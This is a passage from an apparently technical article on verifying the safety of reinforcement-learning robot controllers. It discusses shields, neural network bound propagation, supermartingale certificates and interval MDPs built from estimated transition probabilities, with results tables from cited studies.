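| shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| shield faded out gradually | 27 | 5 |

Without a shield, 63% of training runs ended in a violation. If the second column also covers 5,000 runs, the trained policies still failed about 20% of the time.

Shielded robots also learned faster on most tasks, because they survived long enough to find the reward. In the obstacle benchmark, a robot that acts at random without a shield lasts about 12 steps before it falls into a trap. With the shield it cannot fall, and it reaches the exit after about 47 steps on average, so every run gives the learning algorithm a successful example to learn from.

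Shielded robots usually ended with a higher reward too. In avoid, the unshielded robot that settled in a corner scored −100, while the best possible score is 991. In obstacle, one unshielded network tended to send the robot south because that was the best move from most of the cells where the robot might have been, but from one of the others, going south led to a trap.

To test whether an unshielded robot only lacked information, Carr and colleagues gave it the set of its possible positions and the list of actions that the shield would have allowed. It still did much worse than a shielded robot that saw only its ordinary observations. Extra rewards for progress towards the goal sped up early learning but seemed to encourage risky exploration, and the final results were worse.

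The shield made little difference in evade, because it seldom had to intervene and the actions it blocked had only a very small chance of causing a collision. A shielded robot acting at random still reached the exit in only 8% of runs. Two of the five learning algorithms, both variants of deep Q-learning, struggled to find the best policy even with a shield.

### Larger models

A planner can use the same shields. In *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding*, Sheng, Parker and Feng (2023) added them to POMCP, which simulates thousands of possible futures before each action. To handle larger models, they split the grid into rooms and computed the safe states of each room separately, using the safe entrances to the next room as each room's goals.

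Two ways of using the shield were tested. One removes unsafe actions only from the robot's next choice, and the other also removes them from the simulated futures. The table shows the results with shields computed room by room. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1,000, and each step subtracts at least 1.

| Task | States | No shield: return (unsafe states) | Next action only: return | Simulated actions too: return |
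|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuel(9,6) | 470 | 742 (40) | −260 | 761 |
| Refuel(12,8) | 1,081 | −199 (192) | −248 | 934 |
| Rocks(8,4) | 37,000 | 1,013 (0.5) | 407 | 1,092 |
| Rocks(9,6) | 1.2 million | 1,008 (1.9) | −119 | 540 |

No shielded run entered an unsafe state. On the last three tasks, a single shield for the whole model was not ready within an hour.

The negative returns in the fourth column suggest that the robot almost never arrived. If the shield applies only to the next action, the planner still evaluates that action by simulating futures that the shield will later forbid, so it steers the robot toward a route the robot cannot use. Shielding the simulated actions too removes this error, although on the largest task the return was still only about half that of the unshielded planner.

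Two details weaken the safety result. Each figure is an average of ten runs, and ten runs without a failure would show only that the failure probability is below 26%, at 95% confidence, so the claim depends on the proof. The proof assumes that the shield has a complete list of the states the robot might be in, but POMCP approximates that list with a sample that starts with 10,000 draws. A state with a probability of one in 100,000 is missing from the initial sample about 90% of the time. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that the sample has to be large enough.

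In 2025, Carr and colleagues used a similar division for reinforcement learning. They split each grid into quadrants, or into 16 parts when another robot was moving on it, and permitted an action only if every part's shield allowed it. For Obstacle(10), this cut the computing time from 598 to 55 seconds. For Intercept(16,1), which has 49,235 states, the single shield had not been computed after 28 hours, while the divided one took 77 minutes.

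The published model sizes don't support Carr and colleagues' claim that this makes shields possible for environments two orders of magnitude larger. The gain is about fivefold for intercept, where the largest model with a single shield had 9,690 states, and less than twofold for obstacle. They don't list the size of the largest evade model, but 16 parts as large as the one listed would total about 232,000 states, roughly 22 times the largest evade model with a single shield.

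Both divided shields were safe in every run. The 2025 version reached a final success rate of 95%, the same as a single shield, compared with 40% without a shield. During training, its success rate was 75%, compared with 90% for the single shield. The 2025 violation counts for unshielded training are identical to those from 2022 even though some of the tasks differ, so they were probably reused rather than measured again.

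Dividing a shield can also make it stricter. Sheng and colleagues describe a cell whose only safe route leads back into the previous room and then out again. Analysis of the whole map finds this route, but room-by-room analysis misses it and classes the cell as unsafe.

### Several robots without communication

Suppose two robots stand on either side of a free cell. Either may enter it, but not both. If each robot has its own shield and the shields cannot communicate, they must follow a rule fixed in advance for which robot may enter. Otherwise, each robot could choose an action that is safe on its own, and the two could collide.

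*Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) computes a shield for each robot that depends only on what that robot has observed. If several situations fit the robot's observations, the shield allows only the actions that are safe in all of them. Sometimes no action is, which Yang and Yoshida call shield failure. This became frequent when the robots had little room and could see only a short distance.

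They tested robots that chose at random among the allowed actions. The table shows results for a 4-by-4 grid with nine obstacles, which leaves only seven free cells:

| Robots | View radius | Shield | Collision | No safe action left | All reach their targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | – | none | 72.7% | – | 27.3% |
| 2 | 1 | permissive | 0 | 0 | 90.6% |
| 2 | 0 | permissive | 0 | 32.5% | 29.5% |
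| 3 | – | none | 96.9% | – | 3.1% |
| 3 | 2 | permissive | 0 | 2.2% | 53.3% |
| 3 | 1 | permissive | 0 | 41.4% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 1 | cautious | 0 | 0 | 0.6% |

The zeros in the collision column do not cover what happens after a shield fails. A real robot would still have to do something, even if it only stood still, and another robot may be about to enter its cell. The cautious shield never failed, but it often kept the robots where they were, so they almost never reached their targets. Training hardly helped; on a 3-by-3 grid with two robots, policies trained under the cautious shield did only slightly better than random ones.

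### Objections and replies

The most common complaint about shields is that they can keep the robot safe by keeping it from its goal, as the cautious shield does. Requiring the shield to keep the goal reachable partly solves this. Carr and colleagues prove that a robot under such a shield reaches the goal with probability 1 if it keeps trying every allowed action. A policy that samples its actions does this, but a greedy policy could obey the shield and wait forever, so an engineer who switches to greedy execution after training loses the guarantee of reaching the goal. Even with sampling, there is no limit on how many steps the robot may take. If time matters, the engineer can set a limit by computing the shield for a fixed number of steps.

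A second objection is that a robot prevented from making fatal mistakes in training does not learn to avoid them. The 502 violations after the shield was suddenly switched off support this. The simplest solution is to leave the shield on, since it adds little computing time. In the planning experiments, a shielded step took at most 1.4 seconds, about the same as an unshielded one. Fading the shield out worked far better than removing it at once, because the robot met a few penalties while it still had some protection. But fading still left five violations, too many for a task that permits none, so an engineer who removes the shield has to verify the remaining policy separately.

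The evidence also comes mostly from small grids. Alshiekh and colleagues argue that the shield's model can be much smaller than the robot's task, since it only has to include what matters for safety. A shield that keeps the battery from running out needs the robot's position and battery level, but can ignore the camera image and the cargo. This works only if the smaller model includes everything the real robot might do and the two variables take a limited number of values. Real positions and speeds vary continuously, so the safe states cannot be listed without approximation, and engineers often use barrier functions instead.

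## What changes when states and actions are continuous?

On a grid, a program can list every combination of cell and fuel level, but a real robot's position and speed can take infinitely many values. Rounding them makes the list finite but far too long. Position and velocity on a flat floor take four numbers, so 1,000 values for each give 10¹² states, a million times as many as in the chain that Storm solved for the 10-by-10 collision grid. A lidar, a laser scanner that measures the distance to the nearest object in many directions, has 10⁴⁸ possible readings with 24 beams and 100 distance levels per beam. Checking only the rounded values can also miss unsafe actions, because the network can choose a different action between two of them.

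Continuous actions add less difficulty than continuous states. A deterministic policy that outputs a steering angle still gives one angle in each state, so a proof needs only the range of angles over a region of states.

Simulation works as before because it doesn't require a list of every state and action. A proof has to cover whole regions of states at once. Some proofs do this for a single decision, some track boxes of states through time, and others use a function that bounds the risk of a whole run.

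### Bounding a single decision

Step-wise verification checks whether any input in a given region makes a trained network produce a forbidden output. In their survey, Marzari and colleagues give the example of a robot with an obstacle straight ahead. The region contains every lidar reading that sensor noise could produce in that situation, and the forbidden output is "forward".

Bound propagation handles such questions by passing ranges of values through the network instead of single values. Suppose a network receives only the distance $x$ to the obstacle and has one hidden neuron, $h = \max(0,\, 2x - 1)$. The robot drives forward if the margin $m = h - x$ is positive. The true distance is 0.5 m and the sensor can be off by 0.3 m, so $x$ lies between 0.2 and 0.8. Then $2x - 1$ lies between −0.6 and 0.6, $h$ between 0 and 0.6, and $-x$ between −0.8 and −0.2. The margin is therefore at most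 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4.

The upper bound of 0.4 is positive, so it doesn't rule out driving forward. It is too high because it combines the highest $h$, which requires $x = 0.8$, with the highest $-x$, which requires $x = 0.2$. Splitting the range reduces this error. On the pieces from 0.2 to 0.5, from 0.5 to 0.65 and from 0.65 to 0.8, the same calculation gives upper bounds of −0.2, −0.2 and −0.05. All three are negative, so the robot never drives forward.

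Modern tools also track how each neuron depends on the input. Over this range, the line $x - 0.2$ lies on or above $h$. Replacing $h$ with that line gives, without any splitting, $m \le (x - 0.2) - x = -0.2$, which is the exact maximum.

The neuron in this example is a ReLU, the most common type, which outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Once a tool has fixed which neurons are "on", the network is linear and the problem is easy to solve. A tool that keeps splitting the problem into cases until it has settled every neuron is therefore complete, meaning it always reaches an answer. But each neuron can double the number of cases, and 64 neurons have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations. The problem is NP-hard, like the search for a controller of a given size. A tool that stops early can still be sound, meaning any proof it finds is correct, but it sometimes finds none.

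Marzari and colleagues compared verification tools on ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and 300 hidden neurons each, and on policies trained for small control tasks. Many tools performed similarly on ACAS Xu. On the trained policies, tools based on bound propagation outperformed exact solvers as the number of properties grew. α,β-CROWN and ModelVerification.jl, which combine linear bounds with splitting, scaled well on both sets of networks. All the trained policies were fully connected ReLU networks that chose from a finite set of actions. Manganaris and colleagues note that many verification tools accept only shallow or moderately deep networks of this kind, while the most capable robot policies increasingly use transformers and diffusion models.

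### Mapping the inputs behind an action

Enumeration means searching for all inputs that lead to a given output, usually described as a collection of boxes. It shows how much of the input space is affected, which a yes-or-no answer doesn't. An engineer can then collect more training data where the policy fails, or switch to a backup controller there. Exact enumeration is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula.

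The survey's measurements come from *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a sampling method called RF-ProVe. For VCAS, another aircraft collision-avoidance system, the tools had to find the inputs for which the first of nine outputs gets the highest score. The calculation is the same as for finding failures, although these inputs aren't failures. In the table, coverage is the share of the correct region that the boxes contain, and error is the share of the boxes' volume that lies outside that region. Dubins rejoin is a flight task from an aerospace benchmark.

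| Task | Method | Boxes | Coverage | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | exact | 131 | 100% | 0 | 6,352 s |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 0 | 12.8 s |
| VCAS | ε-ProVe | 122 | 90.5% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| Dubins rejoin | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0 | 656 s |
| Dubins rejoin | ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 s |
| Dubins rejoin | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

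RF-ProVe was about 21,000 times as fast as the exact method on VCAS, but it solved an easier problem. If the output were an unsafe action, a monitor that relied on RF-ProVe's boxes would miss nearly a tenth of the unsafe region. The exact method could not handle the larger networks of the other tasks. ε-ProVe was faster than RF-ProVe on cartpole, where a cart has to balance a pole (2 seconds compared with 4.5), and on lunar lander (12 seconds compared with 59), though it used more boxes.

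RF-ProVe first queries the network at 20,000 random inputs and trains decision trees on the answers to divide the input space into boxes. It keeps the boxes where every sampled answer was right, then tests each with 1,379 fresh inputs. If the network were wrong on more than 0.5% of a box, all 1,379 inputs would pass with probability below 0.1%. This is the same calculation as for crash-free runs, and it has the same pitfalls. The 99.9% confidence applies to each box separately. To cover 1,024 candidate boxes together, the Bonferroni correction would require 2,761 inputs per box. RF-ProVe also skips the fresh test if a box contains at least 1,379 of the original inputs, even though it used those inputs to draw the box.

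### Why safe decisions do not add up to a safe run

Suppose a proof shows that no single decision, anywhere in a corridor, moves the robot sideways by more than 1 cm. If there are 50 cm free on each side, the robot can still touch a wall after 50 steps, because the proof does not rule out drifting the same way at every step. Similarly, the Racetrack car can brake perfectly and still crash because it starts braking too late.

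A failed check can also mislead, because the region may contain lidar readings that no real room could produce, and the network's bad choice there would never matter. Recurrent policies make this worse because their memory is one of the inputs, and Marzari and colleagues point out that the usual bounds include memory contents that no real history leads to.

To prove something about a run, a tool needs a model of how the robot moves.

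### Following boxes through time

*Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) combines bounds on a network's outputs with probabilistic model checking. Its algorithm, MOSAIC, handles controllers with a finite choice of actions whose hardware sometimes fails. MOSAIC starts with a box of possible starting states and bounds the network's outputs over that box. If the network might choose different actions in different parts of the box, MOSAIC keeps halving it along its longest side until each part has a single action. For each part, it then computes a new box containing every state the robot could reach in one step, and repeats the process on that box. If a box overlaps a failure state, MOSAIC counts the whole box as a failure.

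In the experiments, each action had a 20% chance of executing twice. Every part therefore leads to one box with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2, and the boxes form a finite MDP. The choices in this MDP represent the unknown position of the real state inside its box, not the controller's actions. PRISM computes the highest failure probability over all these choices, so its result is an upper bound on the true failure probability.

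Bacci and Parker tested two balancing tasks, a pendulum with two state variables and a cartpole with four. The networks had three hidden layers of 64 neurons each.

| Task | Variables | Steps covered | States in the MDP | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pendulum | 2 | 7 | 160,000 to 225,000 | about 50 minutes |
| cartpole | 4 | 7 | up to 75,000 | about 30 minutes |

The larger figure for the pendulum is the size after 50 rounds of refinement, in which MOSAIC splits starting boxes with a high bound and analyses them again. Refinement revealed new safe regions. Before it, a high bound could mean either that the controller was dangerous or that the box was too large, and MOSAIC has no lower bounds to tell the two apart.

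Seven steps, or 0.14 seconds in the standard version of cartpole, is a very short time for a controller trained on runs of up to 1,000 steps. A simple example shows why boxes cannot follow a run for long. A robot is $x$ metres from the centre of its lane, and at each step its controller moves it by $u = -0.5x$, which halves the distance. Suppose $x$ starts between −1 and 1, so that $u$ lies between −0.5 and 0.5. A tool that adds these two ranges computes that the next $x$ lies between −1.5 and 1.5. The computed range grows by half at each step, so after seven steps it extends 17 m from the centre, when the robot is in fact within 8 mm.

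With walls 3 m from the centre, this method proves safety for only two steps. Dividing the starting range into 20 cells of 0.1 m first extends the proof to ten steps. But 20 cells per variable means 160,000 cells for four variables and 64 million for six. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022) note in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* that, in general, the error of such abstractions accumulates at each step, so the finite model has to grow with the length of the run.

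Linear bounds help here too. A tool that keeps the relation $u = -0.5x$ computes the next $x$ as exactly $0.5x$, which removes the problem. With a real network and nonlinear dynamics, the linear bounds are only approximate, and Marzari and colleagues report that they also get looser as the horizon grows.

### Certificates

Certificates, such as the one used to prove that every rover trip ends, support claims about whole runs without tracing each run. For systems with chance, the certificate is a supermartingale. It gives every state a nonnegative value $V$, and from any safe state, the expected value after one step is no higher than the current one. If $V$ is at most 1 at the start and at least 100 in every unsafe state, the robot fails with probability at most 1%.

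To see why, suppose the value is frozen as soon as the robot enters an unsafe state. The expected value starts at 1 or less and never rises. If the robot fails with probability $q$, the frozen values alone contribute at least $100q$ to the expected value. So $100q \le 1$, however long the run lasts.

The rover with two routes has a certificate $V$ for its long route, with values of 100 for a crash, 0 at the goal, and 0.556 at both the start and the halfway point. From the halfway point, the expected next value is 0.005 × 100 + 0.1 × 0.556 = 0.556, which is no higher than the current value. On the short route, the value at the start would have to be at least 0.02 × 100 plus 8% of itself, which makes it at least 2.17. The 1% limit requires a value of at most 1, so no certificate can prove that limit for the short route, which breaks it.

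Žikelić and colleagues also require the expected value of $V$ to keep falling until the robot reaches its target, as in the certificates of Akshay and colleagues. If $V$ is at least $1/(1-p)$ in the unsafe states, this proves that the robot reaches its target without entering an unsafe state, with probability at least $p$. For a system without chance, the conditions apply to the value itself rather than its average. A Lyapunov function falls at every step, which proves that the system settles down. A barrier function proves that a run starting on the safe side of a boundary never crosses it.

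Manganaris and colleagues observe that most certificates cover only these two kinds of property, settling down and staying inside. In *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) use supermartingales to cover any temporal-logic requirement that a policy satisfies with probability 1. They prove that, with a suitable reward and some conditions on the policy, reinforcement learning's estimate of future reward contains such a certificate.

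Suppose a robot tries to dock, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.5, and the reward is 1 for every step in the dock. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the expected return is 100 in the dock and about 98.02 outside. Subtracting these returns from 100 gives a value of 0 in the dock and 1.98 outside. From outside, the expected next value is 0.99, below 1.98, as a certificate requires. The theorem holds for continuous states, but Abate and colleagues tested it only on a finite grid world, where they could calculate the returns exactly. A network's estimate of the return would still need to be checked.

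### Learning a certificate, then proving it

For the rover, a person can check one inequality per state. With continuous states there are infinitely many inequalities, and someone must first find a certificate function that satisfies them. The usual approach is to train a second network as the certificate, with a penalty wherever a sampled state violates one of the conditions. Low penalties on the samples don't prove that the conditions hold everywhere, so a verifier then searches the whole region for a violation. If it finds one, that state is added to the training data and the process repeats.

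*Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024) uses a method that checks a grid of points and relies on a limit on how fast the functions can change. It lists logical solvers and repeated splitting as the alternatives. If a condition's value changes by at most 10 per metre and no state is more than 0.01 m from a grid point, a margin of 0.1 at every grid point proves the condition everywhere. The amount of computation again depends on the number of variables. With 50 grid points for each, two variables need 2,500 points and six need about 15.6 billion. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) avoids a separate check by building the bounds into training, for systems whose motion and noise are continuous in time.

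The largest recent results with reported dimensions come from Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*. Their certificate gives each state a value and labels the state safe if that value is zero or less. The proof has to show that every state labelled safe obeys the safety limits and leads to another state labelled safe. This checks only single steps, but it covers whole runs because each step ends in a state from which the next step has also been checked.

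Earlier work searched for violations one point at a time. Clement and colleagues use decision trees, as RF-ProVe does, to find whole regions of violations and train on samples from them. The certificates are neural networks with two layers of 32 neurons, and a complete solver checks them at the end. The certified share is the percentage of safe states that the certificate covers, counting a state as safe if a 100-step simulation from it had no violation.

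| System | Variables | Certified share, earlier method | Certified share, new method | Total time, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pendulum | 2 | 96.9% | 97.4% | 2 minutes |
| unicycle | 3 | 94.3% | 94.6% | 21 minutes |
| model race car | 4 | none in time | 61.6% | 29 minutes |
| cartpole | 4 | 45.9% | 45.0% | 33 minutes |
| robot arm | 6 | 49.0% | 69.9% | 29 minutes |

The earlier method took longer on every system, but it is unclear how much longer, because its times for the robot arm vary more than three runs could under the stated limit of 150 minutes. The share of safe states that get certified matters as much as the time, since a controller that must stay in certified states loses over half of cartpole's safe states.

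These proofs cover a simple backup controller, not a policy trained by reinforcement learning. A shield uses the certificate to decide when the backup must take over from another controller. The proofs also assume that a learned network models exactly how the system moves. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, calls this kind of assumption a general weakness of neural certificates and shields. Manganaris and colleagues, however, list needing no explicit model as an advantage of certificates. That is true of training, which can use recorded runs, but a proof for all states needs a model of what happens in unrecorded states.

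The race car's certificate assumes a corridor of constant width, and its guarantee may not hold when the model is inaccurate. In a more realistic simulator, with a steering delay and disturbances, the backup controller alone collided in four of five runs. The proof rules out collisions only if its assumptions hold and the car starts in a certified state. The shielded car had no collisions in five runs, which shows only that its collision probability is below 45%, at 95% confidence. It also braked whenever it left the certified region, a reaction the proof does not cover. The shield then steered a real one-tenth-scale car around six obstacles on an unfamiliar track.

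### Three results for cartpole

Marzari and colleagues found no standard benchmarks for verifying whole runs, and attribute this to the difficulty of modelling dynamics, uncertainty and requirements over time. Even on cartpole, which appears in all three lines of work, the running times can't be used to rank the methods, because each method computed something different. RF-ProVe took 4.5 seconds to map about three quarters of the states in which a network pushes the cart in one direction. MOSAIC took about 30 minutes to bound the probability of failure within seven steps when actions sometimes repeat. The method of Clement and colleagues took 33 minutes to certify 45% of the safe states for unlimited time, with a different controller and no faults.

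The whole-run results also leave out the lidar. The race car's certificate takes four numbers as input: the car's distance from its path, its heading error, and the free space on each side. Other software has to extract these numbers from the sensor data, and the proof assumes they are correct.

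## What if the transition probabilities are only estimates?

The guarantee for the rover's long route depends on one number, the 0.5% probability of a crash at each step from the halfway point. If the rover stands still in 10% of these steps, the route meets its 1% limit as long as the crash probability per step is at most 0.9%. A model checker reads the crash probability from the model file, but for a real rover somebody has to measure it.

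Suppose an engineer records 1,000 steps from the halfway point and counts 5 crashes, 100 failed moves and 895 arrivals at the goal. These shares match the model exactly, so a model checker would again compute a crash probability of 0.56% per trip. But the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the crash probability per step runs from 0.16% to 1.16%. At the upper end, the rover would crash on 1.29% of its trips, so the data do not show that it meets the limit. If crashes continued at the same rate, the engineer would need about 2,200 steps in total, with 11 crashes, to bring the upper end of the interval below 0.9%.

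Small errors in a model's transition probabilities can also cause large errors in the result. In the model, the robot that keeps trying to dock has a 0.0005 probability of docking on each attempt and the same probability of breaking, so it breaks before docking in half of runs. If the true probability of breaking is 0.001, it breaks in two thirds of runs. An engineer would need to observe thousands of attempts to notice the difference.

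### Worst-case values from intervals

An interval MDP gives each transition an interval instead of a single probability. It represents every MDP whose probabilities lie in these intervals and add up to 1 for each action. In *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022) require each interval's lower end to be above zero, so that no transition can vanish and change which states the robot can reach.

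A model checker can compute the lowest crash probability that a policy can guarantee in all of these MDPs. It uses value iteration with one extra step:

$$v_{k+1}(s) = \min_a \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\, v_k(s').$$

Here $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ contains all probability distributions that fit the intervals for action $a$ in state $s$. The minimum picks the policy's action, and the maximum picks the worst probabilities. For a trained policy, the program leaves out the minimum and uses the policy's action.

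The maximum is easy to compute. The program gives every possible next state its lowest allowed probability, then hands out what is left, starting with the next state that has the highest crash probability. For the rover's 1,000 steps from the halfway point, this gives:

| Next state | Count | Interval | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| crash | 5 | 0.0012 to 0.0133 | 0.0133 |
| halfway point | 100 | 0.079 to 0.125 | 0.1167 |
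| goal | 895 | 0.870 to 0.917 | 0.8700 |

The lowest probabilities that the three intervals allow add up to about 0.95. In the worst case, the crash state gets as much of the remaining 0.05 as its interval allows, and the rest goes to the halfway point, where the rover faces the same risk again. The worst-case crash probability per trip is then 0.0133/(1 − 0.1167), or 1.5%.

This is higher than 1.29% because the three intervals must all be correct at once. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error of 5% among them, so each one has a confidence level of 98.3%. The same correction works for a whole model, and the intervals widen slowly as the number of transitions grows. With 10,000 transitions, intervals from Hoeffding's inequality are only 1.87 times as wide as for a single transition.

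If every interval contains the true transition probability, the worst-case bound holds for every policy in the model. An engineer can therefore compare twenty policies on the same data and pick the best without correcting for multiple comparisons. Evaluating each policy with simulated runs would require that correction.

The policy with the best worst case tends to avoid whatever the data cover poorly. Suppose the rover has crashed 20 times in 1,000 steps on the short route and never in 50 steps on the long route. The upper limit on the crash probability per step is 3.1% for the short route and 7.1% for the long one, so the cautious policy chooses the short route, even though it is more dangerous. Suilen and colleagues therefore collect data with the opposite rule, which assumes the best probabilities in each interval. The lower limits are 1.2% for the short route and 0 for the long one,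 so the rover would explore the long route until there are enough data to tell which is safer.

### Model checking without a model

*PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) applies these ideas to an MDP that a program can only sample. Its algorithm computes an interval for the optimal probability of reaching a goal with no time limit. In the "black box" setting, the algorithm receives the initial state, the available actions in each state and a lower bound $p_{\min}$ on the transition probabilities. In the "grey box" setting, it also receives the number of possible next states for each action.

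The algorithm needs $p_{\min}$ to decide when a run is stuck. A robot that has circled through the same few cells for an hour may be trapped, or it may still escape by a rare transition. If an action can leave the loop, each attempt does so with probability at least $p_{\min}$, so the calculation used for crash-free runs also gives the number of attempts needed to rule out an exit. With an error of 1%, this is 919 attempts for $p_{\min} = 0.005$ and 4.6 million for a $p_{\min}$ of one in a million. Without a lower bound, no number of attempts would be enough, just as no fixed amount of training can rule out a leaking pump.

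The algorithm counts how often each action leads to each next state. It then subtracts a safety margin from each observed share and treats the leftover probability as unknown. In one of Ashok and colleagues' examples, an action leads to a dead end four times and to the goal once. At an error probability of 10%, the margin for five samples is 0.48, so the algorithm assigns the dead end a probability of 0.8 − 0.48 = 0.32 and the goal 0. The remaining 0.68 counts fully towards the goal in the upper bound and not at all in the lower bound. The true probability of reaching the goal, 0.5, lies between the resulting bounds of 0 and 0.68. With 500 samples, the interval shrinks to a width of about 0.1.

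The algorithm alternates between sampling and computing bounds. In the experiments, each round began with 10,000 simulated runs, weighted towards the actions that looked best so far. The algorithm allots half the permitted error to the first round, a quarter to the second and so on, so the total never exceeds the limit. A user can therefore stop after any round and still rely on the stated confidence, unlike with tools that recompute an ordinary confidence interval after every run.

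Ashok and colleagues tested 16 problems, including five games with an opponent, for 30 minutes each. The table shows the final interval width for five of the 16 problems. A width of 1 means that the algorithm learned nothing.

| Model | States | Grey box | Black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| consensus | 272 | 0.009 | 0.171 |
| pacman | 498 | 0.0006 | 0.009 |
| wlan-0 | 2,954 | 0 | 0.867 |
| rabin-3 | 27,766 | 0 | 0.026 |
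| firewire | 83,153 | 0.006 | 1 |

The width was below 0.01 on 15 of the 16 problems when the number of next states was known. In the black-box setting, it was below 0.1 on only six problems and stayed at 1 on five. An earlier algorithm with the same kind of guarantee would have needed about 10³³⁸ steps on the consensus model before its first update.

Eight of the grey-box intervals had a width of exactly 0. Samples alone cannot determine a probability such as 0.37 exactly, so the answer to these eight problems was presumably 0 or 1, which can be derived from knowing which transitions are possible, without their probabilities. These results are therefore little evidence of how well the algorithm estimates a crash probability of 0.5%. Even an interval with a width of 0.01 may be too wide to check a 1% safety limit.

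### Getting more from the same samples

Ashok and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality and give every transition an equal share of the permitted error. *What Are the Odds?* improves on both choices. Binomial intervals, such as Clopper-Pearson, reduced the number of samples needed to estimate a whole model by a factor of 1.2 to 1.44. Larger reductions came from finding probabilities that need no estimate. If an action has only two possible outcomes, the probability of one determines that of the other. If a robot can move back and forth among a group of cells indefinitely, the exact probabilities inside the group do not affect its best chance of reaching a goal.

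Another improvement treats part of a model as a single step and estimates only where the robot leaves it. The rover's halfway point is a simple case, because how often the rover stands still there does not affect safety. Of the 900 steps that ended a trip, 5 were crashes and the rest were arrivals. Only one probability now needs estimating, so the 5% allowed chance of error no longer has to be split. With the same data, the upper limit on the crash probability per trip falls from 1.5% to 1.29%.

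To measure the combined effect, the experiments compared how many simulated runs the old and new methods needed for an equally narrow interval, at 90% confidence:

| Model | Old method | New method | Width of the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| zeroconf_dl | 61,140 | 455 | 0.04 |
| pacman | 1,560 | 99 | 0.17 |
| consensus | 5,520 | 754 | 0.34 |
| Mars rover | 77,400 | 41,662 | 0.56 |
| wlan_dl | 2,483,520 | 179,046 | 0.91 |

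Across the nine models tested, the savings ranged from a factor of 2 to 134. But many of the intervals remained very wide. On wlan_dl, 179,046 runs narrowed the answer only to a range covering 91% of all possible values.

### Intervals that follow new data

A robot in daily use keeps producing data, and its transition probabilities may change as its wheels wear down. Suilen and colleagues use intervals that can move and widen again. Each interval starts at almost the full range from 0 to 1 and has the weight of 5 to 10 imaginary samples. New data shift both ends towards the observed frequency of the transition. If the data conflict with the current interval, the program gives the old interval less weight.

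For the rover's 5 crashes in 1,000 steps, with the initial settings from the experiments, the new interval is

$$\frac{10 \times 0.0001 + 5}{1{,}010} \approx 0.0050 \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{10 \times 0.9999 + 5}{1{,}010} \approx 0.0149.$$

*What Are the Odds?* notes that such intervals cannot support PAC guarantees. The reason is that the formula makes them shrink too fast. Their width is about 10 divided by the number of samples, while the random error in an observed share shrinks only with the square root of that number. After 100,000 steps, the interval is 0.0001 wide. If the true crash probability is 0.005, the interval contains it only about 17% of the time, and in about a third of cases its upper end is below the true probability.

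The method did well in experiments despite this. Suilen and colleagues tested it on six small tasks, including a slippery grid, aircraft collision avoidance and a betting game. It was the first method to find an optimal policy on each of them. On a chain of 30 states, it needed about 100 runs, compared with about 100,000 for UCRL2, an established learning algorithm. The worst-case predictions from intervals were usually cautious, while predictions from single estimated probabilities often overstated how well the policy performed.

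To follow a changing environment, the program limits the number of samples the old interval can represent. Otherwise, 100,000 old steps would outweigh 1,000 new ones. In one test, the effects of the actions were swapped partway through training, and only this method found the best policy both before and after the swap. Hoeffding's inequality assumes that all samples come from the same distribution, so its guarantee does not apply once that distribution changes.

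### One wind for the whole valley

Interval MDPs treat the uncertainty in each state separately, so the worst case they allow may be impossible in practice. Suppose a drone flies through ten cells. In five of them, a north wind causes a crash with probability 1% and a south wind is harmless. In the other five, the effects are reversed. If the wind stays the same throughout the flight, the drone crashes on about 4.9% of flights, whichever wind it is. An interval MDP allows a crash probability of up to 1% in every cell, so its worst case is 9.6%, which would require the wind to change between cells so that the harmful one always blows. Galesloot and colleagues avoid this with a finite set of models, one of which applies for the whole run.

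*Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain MDPs* (2019) handles such shared causes by sampling. The model has parameters, such as wind strength, and each sample sets all of them together, producing an ordinary MDP that a model checker can solve. *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs* (2021) revised and simplified the approach. The number of samples needed doesn't depend on the number of states or parameters, because each sample is used only to determine whether the requirement holds.

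*Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes the approach for a drone in a valley. A state consists of the drone's position, one of four kinds of weather and one of eight general wind directions. The parameters determine how the weather changes during the day and how far it pushes the drone off course in different zones of the valley.

Suppose an engineer samples 299 days of weather, and on each of them the best policy crashes in at most 1% of flights. At 95% confidence, such a policy exists on at least 99% of days. But it can be a different policy each day, so the result covers a drone that knows the day's weather in advance and plans for it. To test one trained policy, the engineer would analyse that policy's own Markov chain for each sampled day. If the policy passed all 299 times, its crash probability on a randomly chosen day would be at most about 2%, made up of 1% from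 the days when it meets the limit and up to 1% from days when it might always crash.

The samples have to come from the weather the drone will fly in. The engineer can draw them from recorded days without a formula for the weather distribution, but 299 summer days do not support a claim about winter.

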